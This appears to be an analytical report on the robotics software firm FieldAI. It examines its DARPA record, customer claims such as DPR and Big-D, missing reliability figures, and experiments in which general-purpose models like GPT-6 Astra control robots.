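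The teams also had more help than a customer would. In the final, four people had half an hour to prepare the robots before each prize run, and specialists could repair them overnight. A building firm may have one employee trained on the robot, who also has other work to do. But a patrol robot can learn the layout of a site it visits repeatedly, while a competition robot had one chance in an unknown cave. The building site has easier terrain than the competition course, but it also has people and forklifts moving about, which the course did not.

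The main weakness of these tests is their age. CoSTAR's last DARPA run was in September 2021, more than a year before FieldAI existed, and the eight-course claim dates from 2022. FieldAI has since added trained models for walking, handling objects and coordinating several robots, and none of the trials described here tested them. The history page lists no competition result after 2022. The company could resolve much of the doubt by letting an outside group test its current software on two or three kinds of robot at sites unfamiliar to FieldAI, and publish how many hours each robot ran before it needed human help.

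## Reports from customer sites and robot makers

Since 2022, nearly all the public evidence of how FieldAI's robots perform has come from customers, partners and FieldAI itself, often in joint press releases. These accounts are more recent than the DARPA trials and describe the product investors are funding, but most of the people who wrote them had a commercial interest in presenting it well.

### What the robot does on a site

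Sacra's *FieldAI offers retrofit autonomy upgrade* describes how a robot scans a site. Once FieldAI's sensor box is on the robot, a worker starts a mission from a tablet, and the robot explores the site, taking 360-degree photos and laser scans. Software then lines these up with the *building information model*, a detailed 3D design of the planned building, so a pipe in the wrong place shows up as a difference between scan and design. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026), a joint release with FieldAI, reports that the robots also look for standing water and blocked exits, and can work overnight so that a new record is ready each morning.

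People keep poor records of building sites, mostly because they have more urgent work. Brian Ringley, who has worked at Boston Dynamics since 2019, studied the problem earlier at the office company WeWork. Its superintendents, who managed the sites, had to photograph them daily, but he found that their records were incomplete or out of date. In an undated article with FieldAI's Stuart Maggs, he explained that Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, didn't solve the problem alone because it walks well on building sites but assumes that the structure stays much the same. FieldAI's software is meant to overcome this limitation. Ringley's acknowledgement is some evidence that the limitation is real, since he works for Spot's maker.

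### DPR Construction

FieldAI's best-documented customer is DPR Construction, a large Californian builder that began working with it in 2024. DPR's engineers used to walk a data-centre site with cameras, but now they set a mission on a dashboard and a robot walks the site instead. In a November case study, FieldAI (2025) listed the results of "a phase of deployment": more than 45,000 photos, more than 100 miles walked, four floors mapped, 500,000 square feet of interiors scanned and 125,000 square feet of roof documented.

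These figures probably describe one building, because four floors totalling 500,000 square feet average 125,000 each, the same size as the roof. If the robot's paths were about five metres apart, one complete round of the floors and roof would be about 12 kilometres, and 100 miles would be about 14 rounds. That would take roughly 45 hours at a slow walk of one metre per second. FieldAI did not say how many robots took part or how long the phase lasted, but one robot working an hour a night could have done it in under seven weeks. That would be a useful pilot, but a small one for a company valued at $10 billion.

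The distance is more impressive when compared with the founders' competition record. In CoSTAR's best run at the DARPA final, the robots averaged 545 metres per failure. At that rate, a robot would fail almost 300 times in 100 miles, and DPR would hardly have kept one that needed so many rescues. The actual number of failures on a building site must be far lower, but FieldAI didn't publish it.

Justin Schreiner, DPR's senior superintendent on the project, said in the case study that the system improved documentation and took mundane tasks off his team. He said it might also allow safer and higher-quality buildings as it develops. Construction Dive, a trade news site, reported that DPR sites had helped test the technology but that DPR's venture arm is not an investor in FieldAI, so DPR has less reason to flatter the company than some partners do.

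The same evidence appears in several places. Cen and Sacra both repeat FieldAI's figures for DPR without measuring anything themselves. A Boston Dynamics case study quotes an unnamed superintendent at a top-ten construction firm, in words so close to Schreiner's that he is almost certainly the same man. FieldAI then published the same case study on its own blog, so what look like three testimonials almost certainly all come from Schreiner.

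### A builder that bought more

Big-D Construction is better evidence of repeat business. FieldAI's *Bringing General-Purpose Robots to Every Construction Site* (2026) names three of the builder's employees. Bronson Dupaix, a superintendent, said his team had been spending five hours on each walk around the site with cameras and scanners. Shaun Orr, an executive, said enthusiastic feedback from the project team had made "a bigger investment pretty easy". Chantelle Menlove, a director, was setting up two more robots on another site when the first superintendent to use a robot called to ask for one on his next job.

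Big-D expanded after more than two years of trials, so it had time to find the faults. But "two more robots" is the only quantity in the account, and two years is a long wait for a larger order. FieldAI will need later customers to decide faster than Big-D did if it is to grow fast enough to justify its valuation.

Construction Dive cited a 2025 survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds in which favourable ratings of new equipment rose from 74% to over 95% in a year, while the share of contractors actively using robots fell from 65% to 46%. One possible explanation is that disappointed firms gave up their robots and stopped rating them. The survey covers many kinds of machines, and its respondents may have changed between the two years, so it is weak evidence about FieldAI. But case studies are open to the same bias, because a company rarely publishes one about a customer that left.

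### The claim of 90% less inspection time

The joint release with Boston Dynamics says the partnership cut inspection and documentation time by more than 90% "compared to manual processes". It doesn't name a customer or say how many sites were involved or who measured the saving. The later Boston Dynamics case study attributes the saving to "customers", again without naming any, and Cen repeats the claim.

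The 90% saving is probably measured against a person walking the site with a camera. That took five hours per walk in Dupaix's case, and a full workday every week for a superintendent on a data-centre project that Maggs described. A 90% saving would cut those times to half an hour and 48 minutes, which is believable if only human time is counted, because the robot does the walking.

The claimed saving is less certain if the robot needs help. Suppose a worker spends 15 minutes starting each mission and checking the results, and one mission in five requires an hour-long rescue. Each mission then takes an average of 27 minutes of human work instead of 300, a saving of 91%. If one mission in three needs rescuing, the saving drops to 88%. The claim therefore depends on a failure rate that neither company has published, and on whether the measurement included rescues.

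Even if the 90% figure is accurate, FieldAI's software may account for little of the saving. Boston Dynamics claims a saving of over 95% for the builder Turner Construction, which used Spot with software from DroneDeploy, a company that collects and analyses images of building sites. The two percentages come from different sites and probably different methods, so they don't show that DroneDeploy is better, but they suggest that most of the saving comes from sending a robot instead of a person. FieldAI's software should specifically reduce the time spent making maps and changing routes when the building changes. A builder would have to run both systems on the same site for several months to measure that reduction.

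At an assumed labour cost of $75 an hour, saving four and a half hours every working day is worth only about $84,000 a year per site, and saving that much once a week is worth about $17,000. If FieldAI's average customer pays its $4.5 million over three years, it would need daily walks at about 18 sites to recover the cost from labour savings alone. A national builder may well have that many sites, but FieldAI's case is stronger if the robots also catch expensive mistakes.

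The Boston Dynamics case study says that customers avoided millions of dollars in potential overruns, but gives no example. Maggs said that on one project, FieldAI's software compared laser scans with the design for more than 50,000 installed parts and found 14 critical clashes in a month, saving over 500 hours of manual work. That is about 36 seconds per part, a plausible time for a person to check one. But without the software, a builder would probably have checked only a sample, which would have taken less than 500 hours. Finding the 14 clashes was more valuable than the time saved, though how valuable depends on what each would have cost to fix later and how many false alarms the staff had to dismiss.

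### How many missions would show 99.999% reliability

Agha's 99.999% figure is a goal for industrial robots, and he has not said that FieldAI's robots have reached it. If measured per mission, it would mean one failure in 100,000 missions.

A tester can work out how long a perfect record would have to be to support that figure. If each mission fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that fails once in 100,000 missions has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 without a failure, so a clean record of that length would prove little. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p*, the chance of such a record at that rate must be at most 5%:

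(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.00001, *n* is 299,572, or about 300,000 missions. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the same number. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000 missions.

In March, Agha mentioned several hundred "mission deployments". FieldAI has not said that each was one mission or that none failed, but if both were true, the deployments would support a much weaker claim.

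| Missions in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The calculation assumes that every mission has the same chance of failure, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that someone records every failure. The first two assumptions don't hold on building sites, where ice or a new kind of scaffolding can make every robot fail at once. FieldAI also keeps updating its software, and strictly, each update restarts the count, although engineers can carry over some confidence if the change is small.

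Agha may have meant something larger by a "mission deployment", such as a robot stationed at a site and sent out every night. With 500 such robots, FieldAI could collect 300,000 missions in about 20 months. A large fleet could therefore meet the standard, and FieldAI may already have far more data than it has published. Counting decisions instead of missions would make the standard too easy to meet. A robot can make 300,000 decisions in little more than one shift, and they aren't independent. If it mistakes a glass wall for open space, it will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later.

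Agha's standard should also define "failure", with different targets for getting stuck, damaging property and injuring people. A photography robot may still be worth having if it gets stuck once in 50 missions, but perhaps not if it knocks a worker off a ladder once in 100,000. Besides counting missions, engineers can address the worst accidents by limiting the robot's speed, testing the emergency stop separately and simulating rare situations.

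### The figures FieldAI has not published

The most useful missing number is how often a person has to step in, per hour or per mile. Boston Dynamics says in its case study only that Spot can finish missions "without frequent resets or manual correction", which implies that some are necessary. The number matters to investors as well as site managers because FieldAI's costs will look like a software company's if one technician can look after a hundred robots, but more like a staffing agency's if each can look after only five.

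FieldAI has also not published a count of incidents such as collisions, falls near workers or damaged equipment. It has not said how many customers renew when their first contract ends. Big-D's expansion is a good sign, but a renewal rate would also account for the customers who left.

It is hard to tell from FieldAI's statements how much its number of sites has grown. In August 2025 the company claimed testing and deployments across "hundreds" of industrial environments. In September 2026 Agha spoke of deployments at "hundreds of sites worldwide", in a statement carried by Compact Equipment's *Caterpillar Forms Industrial Innovation Partnership with FieldAI*.

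### Partners outside construction

FieldAI's agreement with Certis, a Singaporean security company, is mostly a plan. Certis (2026) announced in February that FieldAI's software would guide patrol robots in places such as transport hubs and factories. The robots would connect to Mozart, Certis's platform for coordinating guards, machines and control rooms. FieldAI opened a Singapore office to support the work. The announcement describes most of the patrols in the future tense and doesn't give a contract value or the number of robots.

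The machinery maker Caterpillar is better known, but its agreement is no firmer. Caterpillar (2026) announced the collaboration on 2 September. *Caterpillar and FieldAI Advance AI-Powered Jobsite Tech* (Calloway, 2026), published on the trade site Mining Markets Report, lists four early uses: robot inspections, digital copies of sites, earlier warnings of risk and simulations for planning work. Calloway also noted that Caterpillar had not disclosed financial terms or specific sites, and that it hadn't singled out its mining business. The last point matters because mining is one of the industries FieldAI mentions most often.

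Nvidia is both an investor in FieldAI and a supplier to it. According to Cen, FieldAI uses Nvidia's software to turn recordings from real sites into 3D simulations, where it can train robots without sending them back to those sites. FieldAI published two announcements about this work on 16 March 2026. The partnership could make training cheaper, but a deal with a supplier doesn't show demand for FieldAI's product.

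Hyundai Motor Group, the Korean carmaker that controls Boston Dynamics, invested in FieldAI in February. Orange County Business Journal's *Robotics Startup FieldAI Says It Received Investment from Hyundai* confirmed the investment with a FieldAI statement that gave no amount. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Invests in U.S. Robotics Software Firm, Expands Global Partnerships* reported an amount of several million dollars. At a $2 billion valuation, $5 million would have bought about 0.25% of the company. An investment that small is weak evidence that Hyundai has chosen FieldAI's software for its own robots.

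### Defence work

Stanciuc listed defence companies among FieldAI's buyers, but little public information exists about what they bought. FieldAI has a subsidiary for government work, FieldAI Federal. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Detroit Defense (2025), which fits equipment to military vehicles and maintains them. Detroit Defense would install FieldAI's off-road driving software in new or existing vehicles. The release names no army, order or price.

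FieldAI's *Field Foundation Models (FFMs)*, a page for federal customers, describes robots that collect images and map rough terrain where GPS doesn't work. It doesn't mention weapons or name an agency. According to a reposted FieldAI job advertisement, the federal team works on projects connected to the US government, so the company probably does some government work. That work may be secret, or FieldAI may be a subcontractor not named on the award.

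FieldAI and Overland AI both came out of DARPA's RACER programme, but only Overland AI, which grew out of the University of Washington's team, has named a military buyer and the value of an award. Army Times (2025) reported that the US Army had chosen Overland AI as one of three start-ups to develop self-driving squad vehicles. The company later announced a Marine Corps production award with a base value of $20 million.

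DARPA reported that soldiers used RACER vehicles as long-range scouts in a November 2025 exercise, sending them 12 to 15 kilometres into enemy territory in place of human scouts. The exercise shows that the army can use such technology, but DARPA did not say that any of the vehicles ran FieldAI's product, so it shouldn't count as a FieldAI deployment.

### Who will supply the robot's software

FieldAI depends on robots made by other companies, which can write their own software or choose another supplier. Boston Dynamics, its most prominent hardware partner, is doing both. On 5 January 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced an agreement with Google DeepMind to put Google's Gemini Robotics models into its Atlas humanoids. Its partnership with FieldAI, announced two months later, concerns its robot dog, Spot, and FieldAI promised to build one of the world's largest fleets of robot dogs run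 by an outside company.

That division between Atlas and Spot did not last long. eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act* reported that a Gemini-based inspection service went live for enrolled Spot customers on 8 April. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Boston Dynamics adapts the service to each customer's facility and uses the customer's data to improve it, without sharing that data with anyone else. The service does not replace software that navigates unmapped buildings. It interprets images from Spot's cameras, and FieldAI also sells interpretation of what the robot sees, so the two products now overlap.

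Cen considers this kind of competition one of FieldAI's main risks. A manufacturer that trains models on its own sensors and motors may get better results than a supplier that has to support many machines. It might use FieldAI to reach the market sooner, gather data and then bring the work in-house. Hyundai Motor Group has a roughly similar plan to use data from working robots to keep improving its AI models. The effort centres on Boston Dynamics, with Google DeepMind and Nvidia as partners. Caterpillar is also developing its own self-driving excavators and loaders, according to Mining Digital's *Caterpillar AI Collaboration On Mining And Construction*, and has assigned inspection and site monitoring to FieldAI. General-purpose AI models could also compete with FieldAI, since *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes using them to direct a robot's separate navigation and handling skills.

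FieldAI's supporters can reasonably reply that a builder or army that owns robot dogs, drones and wheeled vehicles from several makers doesn't want a different control system for each. Detroit Defense promotes its partnership with FieldAI Federal by promising one interface for a whole fleet without dependence on a single manufacturer. Boston Dynamics has little reason to write software for a competitor's robot, so an independent supplier has an advantage with mixed fleets.

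The public examples don't yet test that advantage. Spot is the only robot named in the construction accounts, and FieldAI has not published results from a customer running several makers' machines together. Big-D's Menlove said she expected different types of robots to work together in the future. The owner of a mixed fleet may also prefer to control the common system itself. Certis already has Mozart, and in May it signed up a second robotics company, IntBot (2026), to develop humanoid concierges. FieldAI is one of several replaceable suppliers there.

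The other reply is that an independent supplier can learn from many kinds of robots on many customers' sites, while a manufacturer mostly learns from its own machines. This is plausible for movement, as in Agha's example of the wet concrete, but much weaker for understanding photographs of building sites. DroneDeploy says it has collected images covering 20 trillion square feet at 3 million sites, along with 120,000 labelled examples of safety problems. Most of that probably comes from drones and people with cameras, so a robot can't learn from it how to recover from a slip. But for recognising a missing handrail, the collection is far larger than anything FieldAI has described.

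Boston Dynamics has a good reason to cooperate with FieldAI for now, because every builder that signs up for FieldAI's software on Spot also needs the robot. That reason would weaken if Boston Dynamics' own software could handle a changing building. FieldAI could move to other robot dogs, but it would have to persuade customers to replace machines they had already bought, and a large part of its pitch is that customers can keep their existing robots.

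## Experiments with general-purpose AI models that control robots

Investors valuing FieldAI at $10 billion are paying partly for the chance that its software will become a general-purpose system for controlling robots. In September 2026, about a month before Business Insider reported the deal, OpenAI released a model that could already do some of that work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promoted the model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. Within weeks, researchers had connected it to robot arms, wheeled robots and humanoids and found that it could control them without further training.

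Anyone can pay OpenAI by use for access to Astra. If a model rented this way can steer a robot safely through a building, a builder or robot maker may not need FieldAI. If it can only decide where the robot should go, the robot still needs other software to get there without falling over, and FieldAI could sell that software.

### Three ways to connect Astra to a robot

In the simplest arrangement, Astra chooses each movement itself. It receives camera images and the robot's current position and replies with a target, such as a point for the gripper to reach. Ordinary geometry software converts the target into joint angles and moves the arm. Astra then gets new images and chooses the next target.

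Astra can also supervise a specialised model, usually a vision-language-action model. The specialised model proposes a series of movements, and Astra accepts, corrects or replaces them. Most of the motion still comes from the specialised model.

Alternatively, Astra can write a program that controls the robot. The program reacts much faster than Astra because it runs without calling Astra, but it can only handle situations that Astra wrote code for. In a test reported in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Astra wrote programs that played a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending new joint commands every 0.05 seconds.

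Nvidia's researchers tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated handling tasks. It succeeded 66.3% of the time when it generated movements directly and 74.8% when it worked through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%.

### RoboDojo: strong on instructions, weak on precision

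Zhang and colleagues ran the first full comparison of Astra with a public leaderboard of specialised models. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and gave Astra 50 attempts at each. Astra chose every movement itself, with up to 100 calls to the model per attempt. It succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. The best of the 40 specialised models, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%.

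| RoboDojo category | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 did better in three of the five categories. Without the open-ended tasks, it would lead Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%. Results on single tasks differ even more. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model exceeded 1%. But Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues also helped Astra by giving it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised models did not receive.

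Astra's 22% success rate is too low to be useful on a building site, but it is much higher than the 0.88% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored with the same set-up. Other teams then raised Astra's score by changing only the software around it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists a result of 69.9% with a small set of general tools, and 85.0% when the team added about a page of guidance per task. These scores depend heavily on the rules. Another system's score fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers applied RoboDojo's limit on the number of steps, because 97 of the system's 99 successes had come after that limit.

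Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms. They stopped the official tests because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

### Navigation is closest to FieldAI's business

FieldAI's robots mostly walk through buildings and photograph them, so a model that can't put a tube in a rack might still do much of their work. Navigation results therefore matter more to the company than RoboDojo scores. The most useful navigation results are in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026).

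The team had Astra steer a virtual robot through simulated indoor spaces, using one forward-facing camera and no map, GPS or depth sensor. Software converted its decisions into 25-centimetre steps and 30-degree turns. Two tests required Astra to follow written directions, and two required it to find an object of a given type. Astra made 50 attempts at each test, and the team ran several specialised navigation models on the same routes. The table compares Astra with LightNav-0, which had the same camera view. "Directness" is the length of the shortest route as a share of the distance travelled, averaged over successful attempts. It was calculated here from the published scores.

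| Test | Astra: success | LightNav-0: success | Astra: directness | LightNav-0: directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written route (R2R) | 78% | 58% | 84% | 93% |
| Written route (RxR) | 92% | 72% | 84% | 89% |
| Object search (MP3D) | 56% | 20% | 40% | 42% |
| Object search (HM3D) | 82% | 66% | 53% | 57% |

Astra reached its goal far more often than LightNav-0 on every test. Its successful object searches were at least about twice as long as necessary, and ten of its 50 MP3D attempts ran out of moves. LightNav-0's successes were slightly more direct, although they may have come on easier routes. The Galbot Team also put LightNav-0 at a disadvantage by replacing its usual camera settings with Astra's. SPAN-Nav, a specialised model with three camera views, came closer to Astra on the R2R routes, reaching the goal in 70% of attempts.

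A general-purpose model using a single camera can beat specialised ones, which is bad news for a company that sells robot navigation. Long detours would drain a robot's battery, but a nightly patrol is more like following a known route than searching for an object, and Astra did better at following routes.

However, these tests leave out much of what FieldAI sells. The virtual robot couldn't slip or tip over, and on the written routes the simulator let it slide along obstacles. Astra also didn't have to decide whether a particular robot could cross a pile of rubble, which the founders' STEP method is meant to do. It passed a route test if it stopped within three metres of the goal, but a robot that compares a pipe with the building's design has to know its position to within centimetres. Astra would need separate mapping software for that.

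### Twelve benchmarks and eight real robots

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the Joint Research Team (2026) tried to find the upper limit of Astra's ability. Where demonstrations were available, Astra first studied them and wrote itself notes and reusable code. The team also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps on most of the 12 benchmarks. Under these generous conditions, Astra scored 81.9% on RoboDojo and around 90% on written routes.

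The extra steps helped much less on LHPR-VLN, a test of long journeys with several destinations. Astra's success rate there was the lowest of the 12. It could get stuck on the way to one destination, lose track of its plan and wander. A patrol of a building site also has many stops, so the 92% from the Galbot Team's shorter routes may be a poor guide to performance on patrols.

The team then tested Astra on eight real robots, giving it written guidance from a person but no demonstrations. Each attempt normally had a one-hour limit. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. A wheeled robot with an arm completed its navigation and search task in nine of 23 attempts, or 39%. This task differed from the simulated ones, so the lower success rate does not show how much worse Astra performs on real robots than in simulation. Of the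 published experiments, the wheeled-robot test is the closest to a field trial of Astra doing FieldAI's job, and its success rate is far too low for a customer.

A smaller result is more worrying for FieldAI because it shows how a robot maker could combine its own software with a rented model and leave FieldAI out. A Unitree humanoid turned, walked to its target and stopped in all three attempts, though three attempts are little evidence of reliability. Astra sent speed commands directly to Unitree's own walking software, without another company's navigation model in between.

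*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results on real robot arms. Astra reliably did simple pick-and-place tasks without demonstrations, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall and failed some tasks completely. The causes of failure included unsafe grips and movements the arm couldn't physically make.

### How long the robot has to wait

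Most of these simulators pause while Astra computes. In the Galbot Team's walking test, Astra needed 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each, to produce 30 seconds of motion. The calls took about two and three-quarter hours in total, and the robot didn't reach its goal. A specialised motion planner took about 0.08 seconds per plan and got the robot to the goal in 13 seconds.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that the figure of 18.56 seconds for one decision comes from Nvidia's *Astranomy*, the study behind the RoboLab-120 results. Response times in other experiments vary widely. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) measured complete responses, including the wait for the provider's servers. For *RoboICL* (2026), which tested learning from examples, the averages below are the total response time divided by the number of calls.

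| Experiment | What Astra was doing | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|
| RT-Safe | Choosing moves on simulated streets | 7.7 |
| *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* | Handling objects by sight, with or without touch | 14 to 15 (median) |
| *Astranomy* | Moving a robot arm directly | 18.56 |
| *RoboICL* | Picking up objects; lining up blocks | 36; 52 |
| Galbot Team | Generating a humanoid's walking movements | 39.86 |

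The slow responses matter as well as the typical ones. In the sight-and-touch experiment, one response in ten took longer than about 45 seconds.

According to Cen, FieldAI's onboard software responds in under 0.1 seconds, at least 185 times faster than the *Astranomy* figure. A robot walking at one metre per second would cover less than 10 centimetres before FieldAI's software reacted, and more than 18 metres before Astra did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, because one call to it can produce several movements, and FieldAI's figure probably covers fast reactions rather than planning a whole mission. FieldAI's system also includes language models, which presumably take longer than 0.1 seconds.

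Astra also needs a network connection because it runs in a data centre, so a robot in a mine or concrete basement loses its controller when the signal drops. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, argues that this risk and the delay are unacceptable in industrial settings, although a remote model could still plan tasks. FieldAI says its whole system runs on the robot. That advantage may not last. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* mentions several smaller open models for planning robots' work, some in versions that can run on local hardware.

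### Which jobs can tolerate the delay

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) measured the effect of delay by running the same simulations with and without a pause for each of the model's decisions. Eight general-purpose models, including Astra, controlled a robot in a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. On the hardest version of the routes, the robots reached their destination about as often with pauses (91.3% of the time) as without them (94.1%). But removing the pauses reduced the share of trips without a collision, hazard or traffic violation from 19.8% to 0.7%, and raised the average number of collisions per trip from 3.3 to 40.7.

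About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the model was thinking. This figure probably exaggerates the danger, since real people usually walk around a stationary robot. Collisions during the robot's own movements, which are better evidence, nearly doubled from 3.3 to 6.4 per trip. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, total collisions increased to 62 per trip. The models also had no fast safety software beneath them, which any sensible company would add.

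A delay of 20 seconds hardly matters when a robot reads a gauge, checks whether a fire door is closed or compares a photograph with a building's design. The robot can also wait that long to choose the next room or plan a way around a blocked corridor, as long as it stands somewhere safe. Much of FieldAI's inspection work is like this, and it often happens at night on a nearly empty site.

A robot has to balance, place its feet and stop for a forklift without delay. A person who trips begins to recover within 60 to 140 milliseconds, according to figures in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, so FieldAI's claimed response time is about right for a walking robot. A forklift moving at two metres per second travels 37 metres in 18.56 seconds, and greater intelligence can't make up for a delay that long.

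Some jobs are in between, because the robot is safe but its surroundings are changing. In a simulated kitchen, the Joint Research Team had Astra watch an egg and turn off the burner once the egg had set. Astra made the right decision but took so long to carry it out that the egg burned. A robot that watches a site for leaks or fires would have the same problem unless a faster program could raise the alarm.

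### What the decisions cost

AI companies charge by the *token*, a small unit of text or image data that a model reads or writes. The sight-and-touch experiment cost 7,505 yuan for about 8,800 usable responses, or about 0.85 yuan each (12 US cents at an assumed rate of seven yuan to the dollar).

If a building patrol needed 200 decisions at that price, the fees would be $24, and at 18.56 seconds per decision the robot would spend just over an hour waiting. The fees are small compared with the roughly $340 of labour that Big-D might save on each walk under the earlier assumptions, so they would not stop a builder from using Astra for patrols, though a real patrol might need many more decisions.

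Handling objects costs more because the model makes more corrections and rereads a long history. In the Galbot Team's test of ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra used an average of 22.6 million tokens per attempt when it chose every movement itself, and 12.5 million when it supervised a specialised model. At the Joint Research Team's rule of thumb of $1 per million tokens, those attempts cost about $23 and $12. Including failed attempts, each success cost about $87 with direct control and $26 with supervision.

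Calling Astra less often also reduces the delay. *RoboICL* added a component that let the robot reuse some steps without calling it again. For picking up objects, this cut the number of calls from 116 to 60, and the robot succeeded in all five attempts instead of four. For lining up blocks, calls fell from 181 to 121, but successes fell from three to two.

### Will general-purpose models replace specialised software or direct it?

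General-purpose models may absorb most of the robot software business. Astra's navigation results and the improvement on RoboDojo from GPT-5.5's 0.88% support this possibility. OpenAI can spend far more on a model than FieldAI can because its customers pay for better models whether or not they own robots. If general models keep improving at this rate, years of data from building sites may be worth little, as Cen warned. The robot's manufacturer could provide the ability to walk, as Unitree did, and a rented model could provide nearly everything else.

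Delay is the most serious obstacle to this. A smaller model on the robot could be much faster, but it would have to keep enough of Astra's ability. Training can also make a general model safer among moving people, although that training is itself a kind of specialisation. Xu and colleagues trained a model on recorded trips and cut its collisions per 100 metres to about a ninth of the rate with prompting alone.

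The other possibility is that general-purpose models plan while specialised software moves the body. The experiments with supervision give this some support. On the Galbot Team's ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% when it supervised π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. About 86% of the movements followed π0.5's proposals. On tasks for robot hands with fingers, the pair scored 61.6 out of 100, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 alone and 16.6 for Astra alone.

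But a specialised partner is only useful if it is good at the task. On ten simpler RoboLab tasks, Astra succeeded 98% of the time alone and 92% with π0.5, which succeeded 36% of the time by itself. In simulated kitchen tasks, supervision helped with those π0.5 had seen in training, but reduced success from 56% to 36% on new combinations. FieldAI would have to keep its movement software clearly better than a general model's or a manufacturer's.

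For the next few years, the division of labour seems more likely on sites with people, vehicles and bad connections. No general-purpose model in these experiments came close to controlling a robot's balance in real time. But Astra can already choose destinations and interpret photographs, and delays do little harm in those tasks. FieldAI sells those functions too, so it could lose part of its business even if robots still run its software.

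FieldAI could also use a general model for planning. A better planner would make its robots more useful without another year of research, but rivals could rent the same model, so FieldAI would have an advantage only in the parts it built itself.

### OpenAI closes its separate robotics team

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Shao (2026) reported for Fortune that the researchers had joined the main research group and the hardware and applications staff had moved to the product division. OpenAI said it wanted to speed up its robotics work and still planned to bring general-purpose robots into the world. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for a first public demonstration of its humanoid in 2027.

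OpenAI gave a technical reason for the change. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to base their robotics work on video-generation models such as Sora, but Astra and other general-purpose models then proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably now saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

OpenAI had been spending heavily on the specialised approach. Early in 2026 it had about 100 people collecting robot data in San Francisco and was planning a second laboratory, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). In September it was still offering some robotics engineers base salaries of up to $500,000. It gave up its separate robotics team soon afterwards, so it has probably changed its mind about some part of that approach.

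But OpenAI also needed to save money. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. It had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because robot data was scarce, and rebuilt one in 2024. The reorganisation shows which approach OpenAI is backing, but it is not new evidence that a general model can run a robot safely. OpenAI also kept its hardware staff, so it could eventually compete with FieldAI's partners as well as FieldAI.

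### How investors have reacted so far

Investors have shown no sign of retreating from robotics since Astra's release. After the first Astra studies became public, Physical Intelligence held funding talks at a higher valuation and Bedrock announced its latest round. None of FieldAI's main rivals is known to have raised money at a lower valuation since September.

Besides NEURA's round, 宋 lists several other commitments from the five and a half months before the reorganisation. The AI company DeepSeek put about 141 million yuan into Unitree's stock market listing, and the humanoid maker Figure agreed with Nscale to use up to 100,000 AI chips to train its models. These commitments are weak evidence of confidence in independent robot software, because some may have been decided before Astra's release and the recipients mostly make robots, which would still sell if their software came from OpenAI.

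FieldAI's round is just as hard to interpret. The term sheet was in place by 2 October, within weeks of the first robot experiments with Astra, so the investors may have agreed the price before they could consider the results. They could still change their minds before the round closes. Private valuations also react slowly, because a company gets a new one only when it raises money, and a company with poor prospects can delay that for a year or more.

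Changes in price are harder to find than published opinions, which come mostly from engineers and researchers. 宋 reported that people working in robotics doubted that GPT models could replace specialised ones. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, made the argument most favourable to FieldAI. According to O'Shei, he said that robotics companies working on factory floors collect data about those places that general datasets can't reproduce. FieldAI gathers that kind of data on its customers' sites, but it hasn't published a test showing that the data makes its robots navigate better than Astra.
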